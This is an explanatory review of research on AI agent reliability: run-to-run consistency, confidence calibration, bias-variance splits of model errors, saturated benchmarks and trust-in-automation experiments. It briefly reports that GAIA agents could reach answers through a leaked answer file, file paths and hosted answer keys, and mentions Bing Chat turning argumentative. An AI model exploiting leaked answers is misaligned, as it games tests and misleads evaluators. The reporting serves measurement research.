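Consistency and predictability can therefore occur in any combination:

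| | The user can foresee what matters to them | The user cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady system** | A manager has tested a refund model on every kind of request and knows that it always mishandles gift cards. | Another shop uses the same model but has never tested a gift-card refund. |
| **Erratic system** | A company sends 10,000 invoices a month to an agent like B and, from long experience, books enough staff to correct about 4,000. | A supplier is waiting for the agent to process one of those invoices. |

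In each row, the system is the same and only the user's position differs. The second shop could learn what the first knows by testing gift-card refunds. Even if the supplier studied the agent's whole history, the agent would still have a 60% chance of processing the invoice correctly.

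## Repeated-run tests of how steadily models perform

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time may be perfectly consistent, close to random, or somewhere in between, so its consistency has to be measured. The broadest measurements come from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, who presented them at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). All three companies have since released stronger models.

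### The tasks and the scores

Each model attempted two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, each with a single correct answer. People typically get more than 90% of such questions right. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent books, changes and cancels flights for simulated customers. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The choice of tasks made a large difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which succeeded in 52.8% of runs on the original tasks and 71.8% on the verified ones, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google.

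In the protocol, each agent attempts every task five times, then does further runs with five paraphrases of the instructions, with deliberate technical faults, and with changed data formats. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. Rabanser and colleagues group the results under four dimensions of what they call reliability.

Consistency has three parts of equal weight. The first, outcome consistency, compares successes and failures across runs. The second compares how often the agent takes each type of action and the order in which it takes them. The third compares the resources used, such as money and time, through the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Its score is exp(−CV), so an agent whose costs have a standard deviation of half their mean scores exp(−0.5), or about 0.61.

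Robustness is the average of three ratios, one each for faults, format changes and rewording. Each ratio is the success rate under the changed condition divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. A model whose success rate drops from 60% to 45% scores 0.75 for that condition.

The predictability dimension covers only the agent's stated confidence. Its score is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and result, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Calibration and discrimination have separate scores.

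Safety here refers narrowly to whether a model breaks rules, for example by refunding the wrong amount. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the record of each task and grades the severity of any violation. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks with an average severity of 0.6, so it scores 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or about 0.96. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because an average can hide rare but severe failures.

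### What improved in two years

The main finding is that reliability has risen much less than accuracy. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard that accompanies the study, shows scores averaged over both sets of tasks. The models' success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

These ranges exaggerate the lag, because reliability starts much higher than accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest model, already scores 0.69 for reliability because it copes with technical faults and consistently fails most tasks. The most reliable model scores 0.87 and has an accuracy of 74.6%. Compared with Claude 3 Haiku, it has closed 58% of the distance to perfect reliability and 70% of the distance to perfect accuracy, so reliability still lags, but modestly.

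The make-up of the gain casts more doubt on whether models are becoming steadier. Between those two models, robustness rises from 0.92 to 0.94, consistency from 0.72 to 0.82, and predictability from 0.43 to 0.84. About three quarters of the improvement in reliability therefore comes from predictability, a score that depends heavily on competence. A model that reports 90% confidence on every task scores 0.43 if it succeeds 30% of the time and 0.83 if it succeeds 80% of the time, although its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks it failed in either case.

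Reliability improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall reliability of 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA. On GAIA, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behavior is easier on τ-bench because it has a fixed set of tools and a simulated database, while agents on GAIA use the open web. But they used one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for τ-bench and another for GAIA, so they can't separate the effect of the tasks from that of the scaffold.

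Scaffolds can badly distort such tests. When the Princeton team audited the GAIA scaffold, they found that agents could reach the correct answers in three ways: a file in an accessible folder contained them, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some websites hosted copies of the answer key. The team closed these routes for the final version of the study.

### The same task with different outcomes

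The table below compares success rates and outcome consistency for seven of the models. The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that set.

| Model | Released | GAIA success | GAIA consistency | τ-bench success | τ-bench consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.84 | 20.5% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 71.8% | 0.66 |
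| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.73 | 59.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 60.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 82.1% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 79.5% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly twice as many GAIA questions correctly as GPT-5.2 but was hardly more consistent. A consistency score of 0.60 means that two runs of the same task end differently at least 20% of the time, and probably more often, because testing with few runs makes a model look more consistent than it is. Google's models became more consistent on GAIA, rising from 0.73 to 0.83 or 0.84, so the claim that consistency has not improved fits some model families better than others.

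The published τ-bench scores fit three runs per task, although the protocol describes five. For example, the 79.5% success rate in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* is 62 successes in 78 runs of 26 tasks. With three runs, a task scores 1 for consistency if every run has the same outcome, and 1/9 if the outcomes split two to one. GPT-5.5's consistency score of 0.829 on that page therefore means it had mixed results on exactly five tasks. By the same arithmetic, the consistency score of 0.795 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* means that GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks, only one more than GPT-5.5.

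The failures can be divided in the same way:

| | Passed every run | Mixed results | Failed every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12 or 13 tasks | 6 tasks | 7 or 8 tasks |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 or 19 tasks | 5 tasks | 2 or 3 tasks |

Most of the improvement between these two models came from tasks that GPT-5.2 had failed every time. The erratic tasks remained, and they make up a larger share of the newer model's failures. An airline could have listed the tasks that GPT-5.2 always failed and routed those requests to its staff. With the newer model it would have fewer failures overall, but such a list would cover a smaller proportion of them. Twenty-six tasks are far too few to show that this is the usual pattern.

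Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. This is partly because a model that fails most of the time has consistent outcomes. Claude 3 Haiku ties for the highest outcome consistency on GAIA, but it succeeds only 12.9% of the time, and a model with that success rate can't score below 0.55. GPT-5.5, which succeeds 62.8% of the time, could have scored as low as 0.07. On τ-bench, where Claude 3 Haiku succeeded more often, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives it a lower score than GPT-5.5's.

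The comparison between Google's small Flash models and its larger Pro models is fairer, since Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro have similar success rates. Flash does slightly better on both sets of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. However, they set the temperature to zero for models they did not class as reasoning models, including Flash, and left reasoning models, including Pro, at their default settings. The Pro models may have varied more simply because their outputs were randomly sampled. For the models at temperature zero, the scores probably overstate the consistency that users would see at ordinary settings.

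Agents were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for using the same types of action from run to run but 0.53 for using them in the same order. A changing order matters little to a customer who gets the right refund either way, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit. Resource use also varied between runs. GPT-5.5's resource score was 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, which corresponds to typical swings of about 17% and 50% around the average.

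### One question asked ten times

A simpler experiment tested ChatGPT on yes-or-no questions. For *Unstable Intelligence*, published in the *Rutgers Business Review*, Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and three colleagues asked ChatGPT whether research had supported each of 719 hypotheses from business journals. They asked each question ten times in mid-2024, then repeated the test with an updated version in mid-2025. Petrova's *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts* (2026) reports the results but identifies the two systems only as an older and a newer version of ChatGPT.

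ChatGPT was right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and 80% in 2025. In 2025 it gave the same answer all ten times for only 73% of the hypotheses, an inconsistency that a user who asked once would not have seen. For several others, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

The raw accuracy figures overstate how well ChatGPT performed. Cicek and colleagues adjusted for guessing, since a coin toss would be right half the time, and arrived at an effective accuracy of about 60%. In 2025, ChatGPT correctly identified only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. At that rate, an overall accuracy of 80% is possible only if at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%, with perfect consistency.

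Cicek and colleagues advise professionals to repeat important questions, because repetition can expose instability, as it does for the hypotheses on which ChatGPT's answers vary. But when ChatGPT endorses an unsupported hypothesis ten times out of ten, repetition does not reveal the error and may make the user more confident in the wrong answer.

The study is limited to one product, and it treats every published finding as either true or false, although real findings are often mixed. Its advantage over the Princeton tests is that the product cannot take different routes to an answer, so neither a changed web page nor a different choice of tool can explain why the same sentence gets "true" and then "false".

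### Faults, rewording and context

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents handle technical faults better than changes in wording. On GAIA, 13 of the 15 models kept at least 97% of their normal success rate when the researchers injected faults such as timeouts and server errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 95%, and GPT-5.2 kept only 62%.

Agents in the fault test met far fewer errors than its 20% fault rate suggests. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, but in the published code the testing software then retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. An error reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, so about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) return one. An agent that makes 20 calls would meet an error in about one task out of three. The high scores show that agents tolerate occasional errors, but not how well they would perform with a tool that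 fails one time in five.

To test rewording, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction as a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. For example, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". On GAIA, scores for this test ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, with a median of 0.82, so the median model lost about 18% of its successes. The model with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scored only 0.77, which would lower its success rate from 68.5% to about 53%.

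Newer models generally did better. GPT-5.2 scored 0.73 on GAIA and GPT-5.5 scored 0.91, while Google's Flash models rose from 0.69 to 0.88. Some of the remaining loss may come from the paraphrases themselves, because GPT-4o, which wrote them, may have dropped or blurred details. The researchers told it to preserve all the information, but the only filter they describe removes paraphrases shorter than ten characters. The measure can also make models look steadier than they are, because it compares only overall success rates, and new successes can offset new failures.

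The same kind of rewording hurt results less on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues note that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading usually still leads to the right one. On GAIA, a slight misreading can start a different web search, and each later step builds on the results of that search. A shop that tests its refund model with paraphrases therefore can't assume the same model will handle them as well in open-ended research.

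There is less evidence on wider context. A 2025 study described in The Working Prototype's *build for reliability* found that success fell from about 90% to 65% when a conversation ran over several turns. This drop shows lower competence in longer conversations, but does not by itself show whether the failures were erratic. In an older case, Bing Chat's behavior drifted within a single conversation. After Microsoft launched it in 2023, users found that it became argumentative or professed feelings for them in long exchanges, and the company responded by limiting their length.

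### Confidence as a warning

If users can't predict a model's failures from past runs, they might still be able to spot them from the model's confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination, which users need to identify likely failures, has not improved steadily. Their discrimination score is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

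Google's Flash models show the two moving in opposite directions. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79 and discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The better calibration need not reflect any better self-assessment. If a model reported 100% confidence in every answer, its calibration score would equal its success rate and its discrimination would be 0.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes very close to this:

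| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Success rate | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The most likely explanation is that the model's confidence was almost always high, and its calibration improved because it was right more often. A shop could estimate the model's overall success rate from these confidence levels, but they would barely help it choose which refunds to check.

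The highest calibration score on GAIA was 0.97, from a model with a success rate of 68.5% and a discrimination of 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues single out Claude Opus 4.5 as well calibrated on GAIA, and note that its successor, Opus 4.7, was consistently less confident than its results justified. On τ-bench, discrimination rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5, though the GPT-5.5 figure is based on only 16 failed runs. For most models on τ-bench, setting aside the least confident answers worked no better than setting aside answers at random.

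All these results concern the confidence a model reports when asked. Access to the model's internal probabilities, or a second model to judge the first, might give a better signal. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-reports because they consider the other methods impractical for typical users.

### The objection that capability will solve the problem

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that testing reliability separately is redundant, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. A model that is always right is also consistent, and it can report complete confidence without being overconfident. They compare this to fairness in machine learning, where a classifier that makes no errors has the same error rate for every group.

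They accept that the argument holds for perfect accuracy, but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep designing harder tests as models improve. While models still make mistakes, two with equal success rates may differ in whether engineers can identify their failures and guard against them. A model may also do well on a benchmark's wording and badly on a slight variation of it.

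Models with similar success rates can differ in consistency and discrimination. On GAIA, two models with success rates of 30.8% and 33.2% have outcome consistencies of 0.73 and 0.58. Near the top of the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash have success rates within three points of each other, but 3.1 Pro has a discrimination score of 0.72 and 3.5 Flash has 0.57. A manager who planned to review the least confident tenth of the answers would have good reason to prefer 3.1 Pro, and could not have learned this from the success rates.

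The part of the reply about ever harder tests is weaker. Harder benchmarks keep the average research result away from 100%, but applying a shop's refund policy does not get harder every year. On a fixed and fairly simple job, a model may be so close to perfect accuracy that it has little room to be inconsistent. The accuracy needed depends on the number of decisions, since even rare failures add up. The shop would also have to measure accuracy on requests in its customers' own words, since a model that scores well on tidy test requests can do worse on messy ones.

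A related objection is that steadiness isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use, and they suggest dropping any of their measures that conflict with the purpose at hand. This concession applies mainly to work where many different outputs are acceptable. It doesn't justify an airline agent that grants a refund on one run and refuses it on the next.

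## Whether errors become more or less random as models improve

A better model makes fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to predict if they appear in some runs and not others instead of recurring on the same tasks.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options and A is correct. Write each run as four numbers, with 1 for the option the model picks and 0 for the others. The right answer is then (1, 0, 0, 0), and a pick of B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The error of a run is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer, which comes to 0 for A and 2 for any other option. Averaged over many runs, the error splits exactly into two parts:

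error = bias² + variance

Bias² is the squared distance between the right answer and the model's average pick. Variance is the average squared distance between individual runs and that average pick. A model that always picks B, a wrong answer, has an error of 2, all of it from bias. If a model instead picks each of the four options a quarter of the time, its average pick is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Its bias² is then 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and its variance is also 0.75.

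Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. For a set of questions, it is total variance divided by total error.

| Model's picks | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Each option 25% of the time | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The last model has much lower total error and variance than the one above it, but higher error-incoherence. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when both fall.

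If a task is scored pass or fail and the chance of passing is p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence on that task equals p. Agent A from the earlier comparison, which always fails the same 40% of tasks, has an error-incoherence of 0. Agent B, which has a 60% chance of passing each task, has an error-incoherence of 60%. With pass/fail scoring, error-incoherence over a set of tasks cannot exceed the average success rate, so a better model can have higher error-incoherence.

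In the Princeton airline tests, for example, GPT-5.5 failed about half as often as GPT-5.2 but had mixed results on almost as many of the 26 tasks, so error-incoherence, corrected for the small number of runs, rose from about 19% to 31%.

### Longer reasoning and less repeatable errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, introduced error-incoherence to ask whether advanced AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 family. All date from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them. The tasks were science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

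The researchers usually collected at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU they also changed the worked examples in the prompt from sample to sample, so some of the variance there comes from the changed context and is not strictly inconsistency. Their main results use a version of the split that compares probabilities instead of squared distances. Two other versions, including the squared one above, gave similar patterns.

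Their firmest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models wrote more while reasoning. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. Difficulty might explain this, because hard questions tend to need more reasoning. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length for that question. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate.

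The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can support more. Longer answers would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model answered them. The experiment doesn't rule this out. The correlation is still useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, because an unusually long chain of reasoning is a sign that another run might reach a different answer.

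The cause matters more to anyone who wants to fix the problem. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, also on LessWrong, proposes that a model may lose track of information it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have a gap in its values. The post suggests repeating the failed runs with the relevant information placed just before the decision. If the model then acts correctly, the first explanation fits. It reports no results from such a test.

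Hägele and colleagues found two ways to lower error-incoherence, one of which is averaging several answers. They drew 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If variance starts as half the error, averaging four answers would cut its share of the error to 20%. An agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as paying a refund.

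A larger reasoning budget, a setting that tells the model to reason longer on every question, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The budget changes how the model works on all its runs, and Hägele and colleagues suspect that it gives the model more room to catch its own mistakes. This is compatible with the finding that longer reasoning goes with more incoherence, because that finding compares runs under the same setting, some of which happened to go on longer. That natural variation had a much larger effect than the budget.

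### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by the length of the largest Qwen3 model's reasoning, as a stand-in for difficulty. They then ran the smaller models on the same groups. Larger models were more accurate on every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though they call that trend noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in all groups, but variance shrank more slowly on harder questions.

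They also built an artificial task in which they controlled the goal. They trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that searches for the lowest point of a surface by taking repeated steps downhill. The surface was a bowl that curved 50 times more steeply in one direction than in another. The training data, written out as digits, paired many positions with the step the optimizer took from each. In testing, a model started at a random point and took its own steps, each from wherever the last one had left it. The models learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster, so error-incoherence rose with size.

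The claim about size drew the sharpest criticism. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM points out that error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell on four of the five groups of questions. RobertM also objects that readers will take "incoherent" in its everyday sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever errs, and a broken program that always gave the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent.

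Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, apologized for the haste of the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He argues that intelligence and error-incoherence are robustly linked in two of three settings, the bowl experiment and a survey in which people ranked animals, organizations and AI models by intelligence and by coherence. Neither tests a language model on real questions, so they add little to the mixed results from MMLU. The revised blog post describes the relationship as inconsistent, which fits the evidence better than the paper's statement that larger models are often more incoherent.

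*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different method. It compared the probabilities that Qwen3 models assign to each possible next token with those of a stronger model, and split the squared disagreement into a bias term and a variance term. Both terms were smaller for the model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) than for the one with 1.7 billion, but variance's share of the total rose from 31% to 49%.

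Chakrabarti's opening claim that bigger models are less reliable also depends on a ratio. On one set of questions that call for long factual answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rate of unsupported claims rose by about half, from 38.3% at the start of an answer to about 57% at the end. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose by about 150%, from 11.1% to about 28%. The larger model's rate grew faster in relative terms but stayed lower throughout, so a reader would still do better with it.

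Other evidence suggests that errors become more alike as models improve. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) sampled 20 answers to each multiple-choice question and examined the questions where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers were often all the same option, and this clustering was stronger in larger models and in those designed for reasoning.

Wrong answers can cluster even when error-incoherence is high. Suppose a model answers a question 20 times, getting it right 9 times and picking the same wrong option the other 11. Shen and Yao's clustering measure is then at its maximum because all the wrong answers match, but error-incoherence in the squared version is 45% because some runs are right and others wrong. Shen and Yao also leave out every question on which the model was wrong only occasionally, which biases their sample toward steady errors.

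Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong option more often if both are generally accurate. Someone who checks one strong model's decision with another may therefore get the same error twice, even if the first model's errors vary from run to run.

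### The 2024 claim that larger models are less reliable

Before anyone had measured error-incoherence, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues examined whether people could foresee where models fail, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They called a model reliable if its errors follow a pattern people can understand and adjust to, which is closer to predictability than to consistency. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from the open BLOOM project. The five sets of tasks covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information, with 15 phrasings for each set.

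Zhou and colleagues first measured difficulty concordance, meaning whether errors fall on the tasks that people find hard. Models did fail more often on harder tasks, but in most areas they still failed at some of the easiest ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard tasks. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed when the user typed "3913 + 92 =". A user who had seen it add 50-digit numbers correctly would have had no reason to check its answer.

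The second measure was avoidance, which includes refusals, evasions and replies that don't answer the question. Early models often gave such replies. Later models, especially those trained to follow instructions, avoided questions less and often gave plausible wrong answers instead. Users lost a warning sign, and the Princeton results suggest that a model's stated confidence is not yet a dependable substitute.

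The third measure, prompting stability, showed the opposite trend. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to how a question was phrased, though pockets of variability remained at every level of difficulty. Only the first two measures therefore support the claim in the paper's title.

Later work has confirmed the improvement in stability. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen3 on paraphrased questions from four datasets. The larger models were more accurate and more consistent, and long reasoning helped with both, but even with reasoning many answers changed with the wording. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that newer and larger models usually cope better with slight changes to an instruction. Its score counts a success only if the model follows all ten versions of an instruction,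 and on that score GPT-5, the best model it tested, did 18.3% worse than on the original instructions. Much of such a drop can come from requiring success on all ten versions, since a model with an independent 98% chance on each would score about 17% lower.

These two studies are about wording, so they leave open whether errors are now confined to tasks that people find hard. Zhou and colleagues note that they did not cover models that use tools or advanced reasoning, which now do most of the demanding work, so their failure rates describe an earlier generation. They warned against assuming that a model that succeeds at a hard task can be trusted with an easier one, and that warning needs to be tested again on current models.

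### The argument from saturated benchmarks

If models approach perfect accuracy, the split between bias and variance in their few remaining errors matters little. Results from 2026 on FrontierMath Tier 4 strengthen this argument. The tier is a set of research-level mathematics problems, mostly written by professors and postdoctoral researchers, with answers that a computer can check. When the research group Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

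Inconsistency was easy to see when scores were low. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six of the 48 problems then in the set. They solved eight different problems in total, and only four of those were solved in both runs. Software may explain some of the difference, since one run used the ChatGPT website and the other used Epoch's own tools. A model that succeeds 97.6% of the time can vary far less. Its outcome consistency must be at least 0.91, and its average chance of solving a problem five times out of five must be at least 89%.

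Two details weaken the inference slightly. Epoch had corrected 12 faulty problems and removed seven, leaving only 43, few enough that a model with a true success rate of 92% would miss at most one problem in about one of every eight runs. The announcement that AI had solved every problem in the tier also combines attempts by different models on different dates, so no single model had to solve them all in a single run.

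OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists further near-perfect scores, including 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive reasoning tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 score depends heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the organization's standard setup, and Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, attributes the 99.9% score to a custom setup. A business that connects the same model to its own software can't assume it will get the higher score.

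Beyond benchmarks, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that AI systems and people working with them have solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. These results show extraordinary competence, but they are weak evidence of consistency. Mathematicians need a proof only once, and if they can check it, failed attempts waste only time and money. This kind of success corresponds to pass@k with an unknown and possibly large k.

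In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes and not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate. They therefore chose 68 open problems in advance and gave each model $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none. Those results date from around September 2026, and discoveries have come so quickly since then that they are a poor guide to current ability, but the method is still the right way to measure how often a model succeeds.

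The saturated benchmarks mostly cover self-contained problems with a clear test of success. Progress elsewhere is less even. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its software engineering index. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, at roughly 40 minutes per task. If each task is graded pass or fail, outcome consistency at that score could be anywhere from 0.20 to 1.

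## Experiments on what people trust

Repeated runs can show how often a model fails and how consistent its failures are, but not how people respond to them. Researchers were studying how people respond to failures in factory controls decades before language models came into use.

### Operators of a simulated milk plant

*Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), by Muir and Neville Moray, reports two experiments that tested Muir's model of trust in machines on a simulated milk pasteurization plant. A pump sent raw milk through a heater. Milk that was too cool went back to the main tank, and milk that got too hot burned and was wasted. Operators could set the pump's flow rate by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. In some versions, the pump did not deliver the flow the operator requested, or its display showed the wrong figure. The operators rated their trust in the pump, along with qualities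 such as its competence and predictability.

Operators' trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they didn't. They also monitored automation less when they trusted it, so they had fewer chances to notice if it got worse.

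Drawing on this work and a later study by Moray and colleagues, Lee and See also report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant one. This is puzzling if trust depends on competence, because the larger fault looks like stronger evidence of incompetence.

The two findings are consistent because an operator can correct for a constant fault but not a random one. Suppose a pump always delivers 10% more than requested. An operator who needs a flow of 100 can request 91 and get almost exactly 100. If the pump instead misses at random by about 2%, the operator can't correct the error because they don't know whether the next flow will be too high or too low. The operator can therefore get more accurate results from the pump with the larger fault. Lee and See add that trust can develop despite a systematic fault if operators find a way to work around it,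 and that people will rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. A shop manager who sends all gift-card refunds to a person is likewise working around a known fault in the refund model.

The questionnaire also makes it hard to separate competence from predictability. In the version that Jieun Lee reproduces in her thesis, one competence question is "To what extent does it produce the requested flow rates?" A pump that misses those rates at random would also score low on this question. Ratings of competence may therefore predict trust partly because they reflect how steady the pump is.

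Trust also took time to change. Lee and See describe experiments in which a fault affected trust most strongly at first, and the effect then faded. An equation that modelled this pattern accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in how operators relied on the automation. If people respond to a language model in the same way, a run of good answers will raise their trust and a run of bad ones will lower it, even with an erratic system like agent B, where neither run helps predict the next answer.

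### The replication

*Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study and records it as failed. Lee and colleagues published that attempt in 2021. Jieun Lee's thesis describes what appears to be the same experiment, which tested the effect of different faults and the order in which kinds of trust develop.

Lee recruited 12 male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. Three crashed the plant by failing to maintain the volume of milk in the main tank, so she analyzed the other nine. Each student operated nine versions of the plant, one for each combination of three pumps and three displays. The pump delivered the requested flow, delivered 10% more, or varied randomly around the request with a standard deviation of 2%. The display was accurate, read 10% too high, or had a random error.

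Muir expected people to base their trust first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. Muir and Moray found the reverse order. In Lee's replication, dependability predicted trust best at every stage.

The results for the faults were mixed. Averaging the trust ratings in Lee's thesis, which run from 0 to 100, gives the following:

| Where the fault was | No error | Constant error | Random error |
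|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 80.3 | 76.3 | 80.3 |
| Display | 83.0 | 79.0 | 74.9 |

The trust ratings for the display follow the pattern that Lee and See describe, with random error lowering trust the most. But operators trusted a randomly varying pump as much as an accurate one and gave their lowest ratings to the pump with the constant fault, though the differences between pumps were not statistically significant. The pump ratings may have followed output instead, since operators pasteurized about 91% of the milk with the constant fault, compared with about 95% when the pump was accurate or varied at random.

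The evidence on displays is weak as well. Lee found a significant difference only between the accurate display and the one with random error, at p = 0.04. Her methods call for a correction for multiple comparisons, but this p-value matches the uncorrected one, so the difference would probably not be significant after correction. The experiment doesn't firmly support the claim that unpredictable faults hurt trust more than predictable ones, but it doesn't refute it either, because a study with nine participants could easily have missed a real effect.

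The replication also differed from the original on competence. Ratings of the pump's responsibility accounted for 76% of the variation in trust, and ratings of its competence for 62%. The responsibility question asked whether the pump performed the task it was designed to do, and the competence question asked whether it performed its function properly. Operators gave similar answers to both, so this difference from the original matters less than it seems.

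### What a single answer hides

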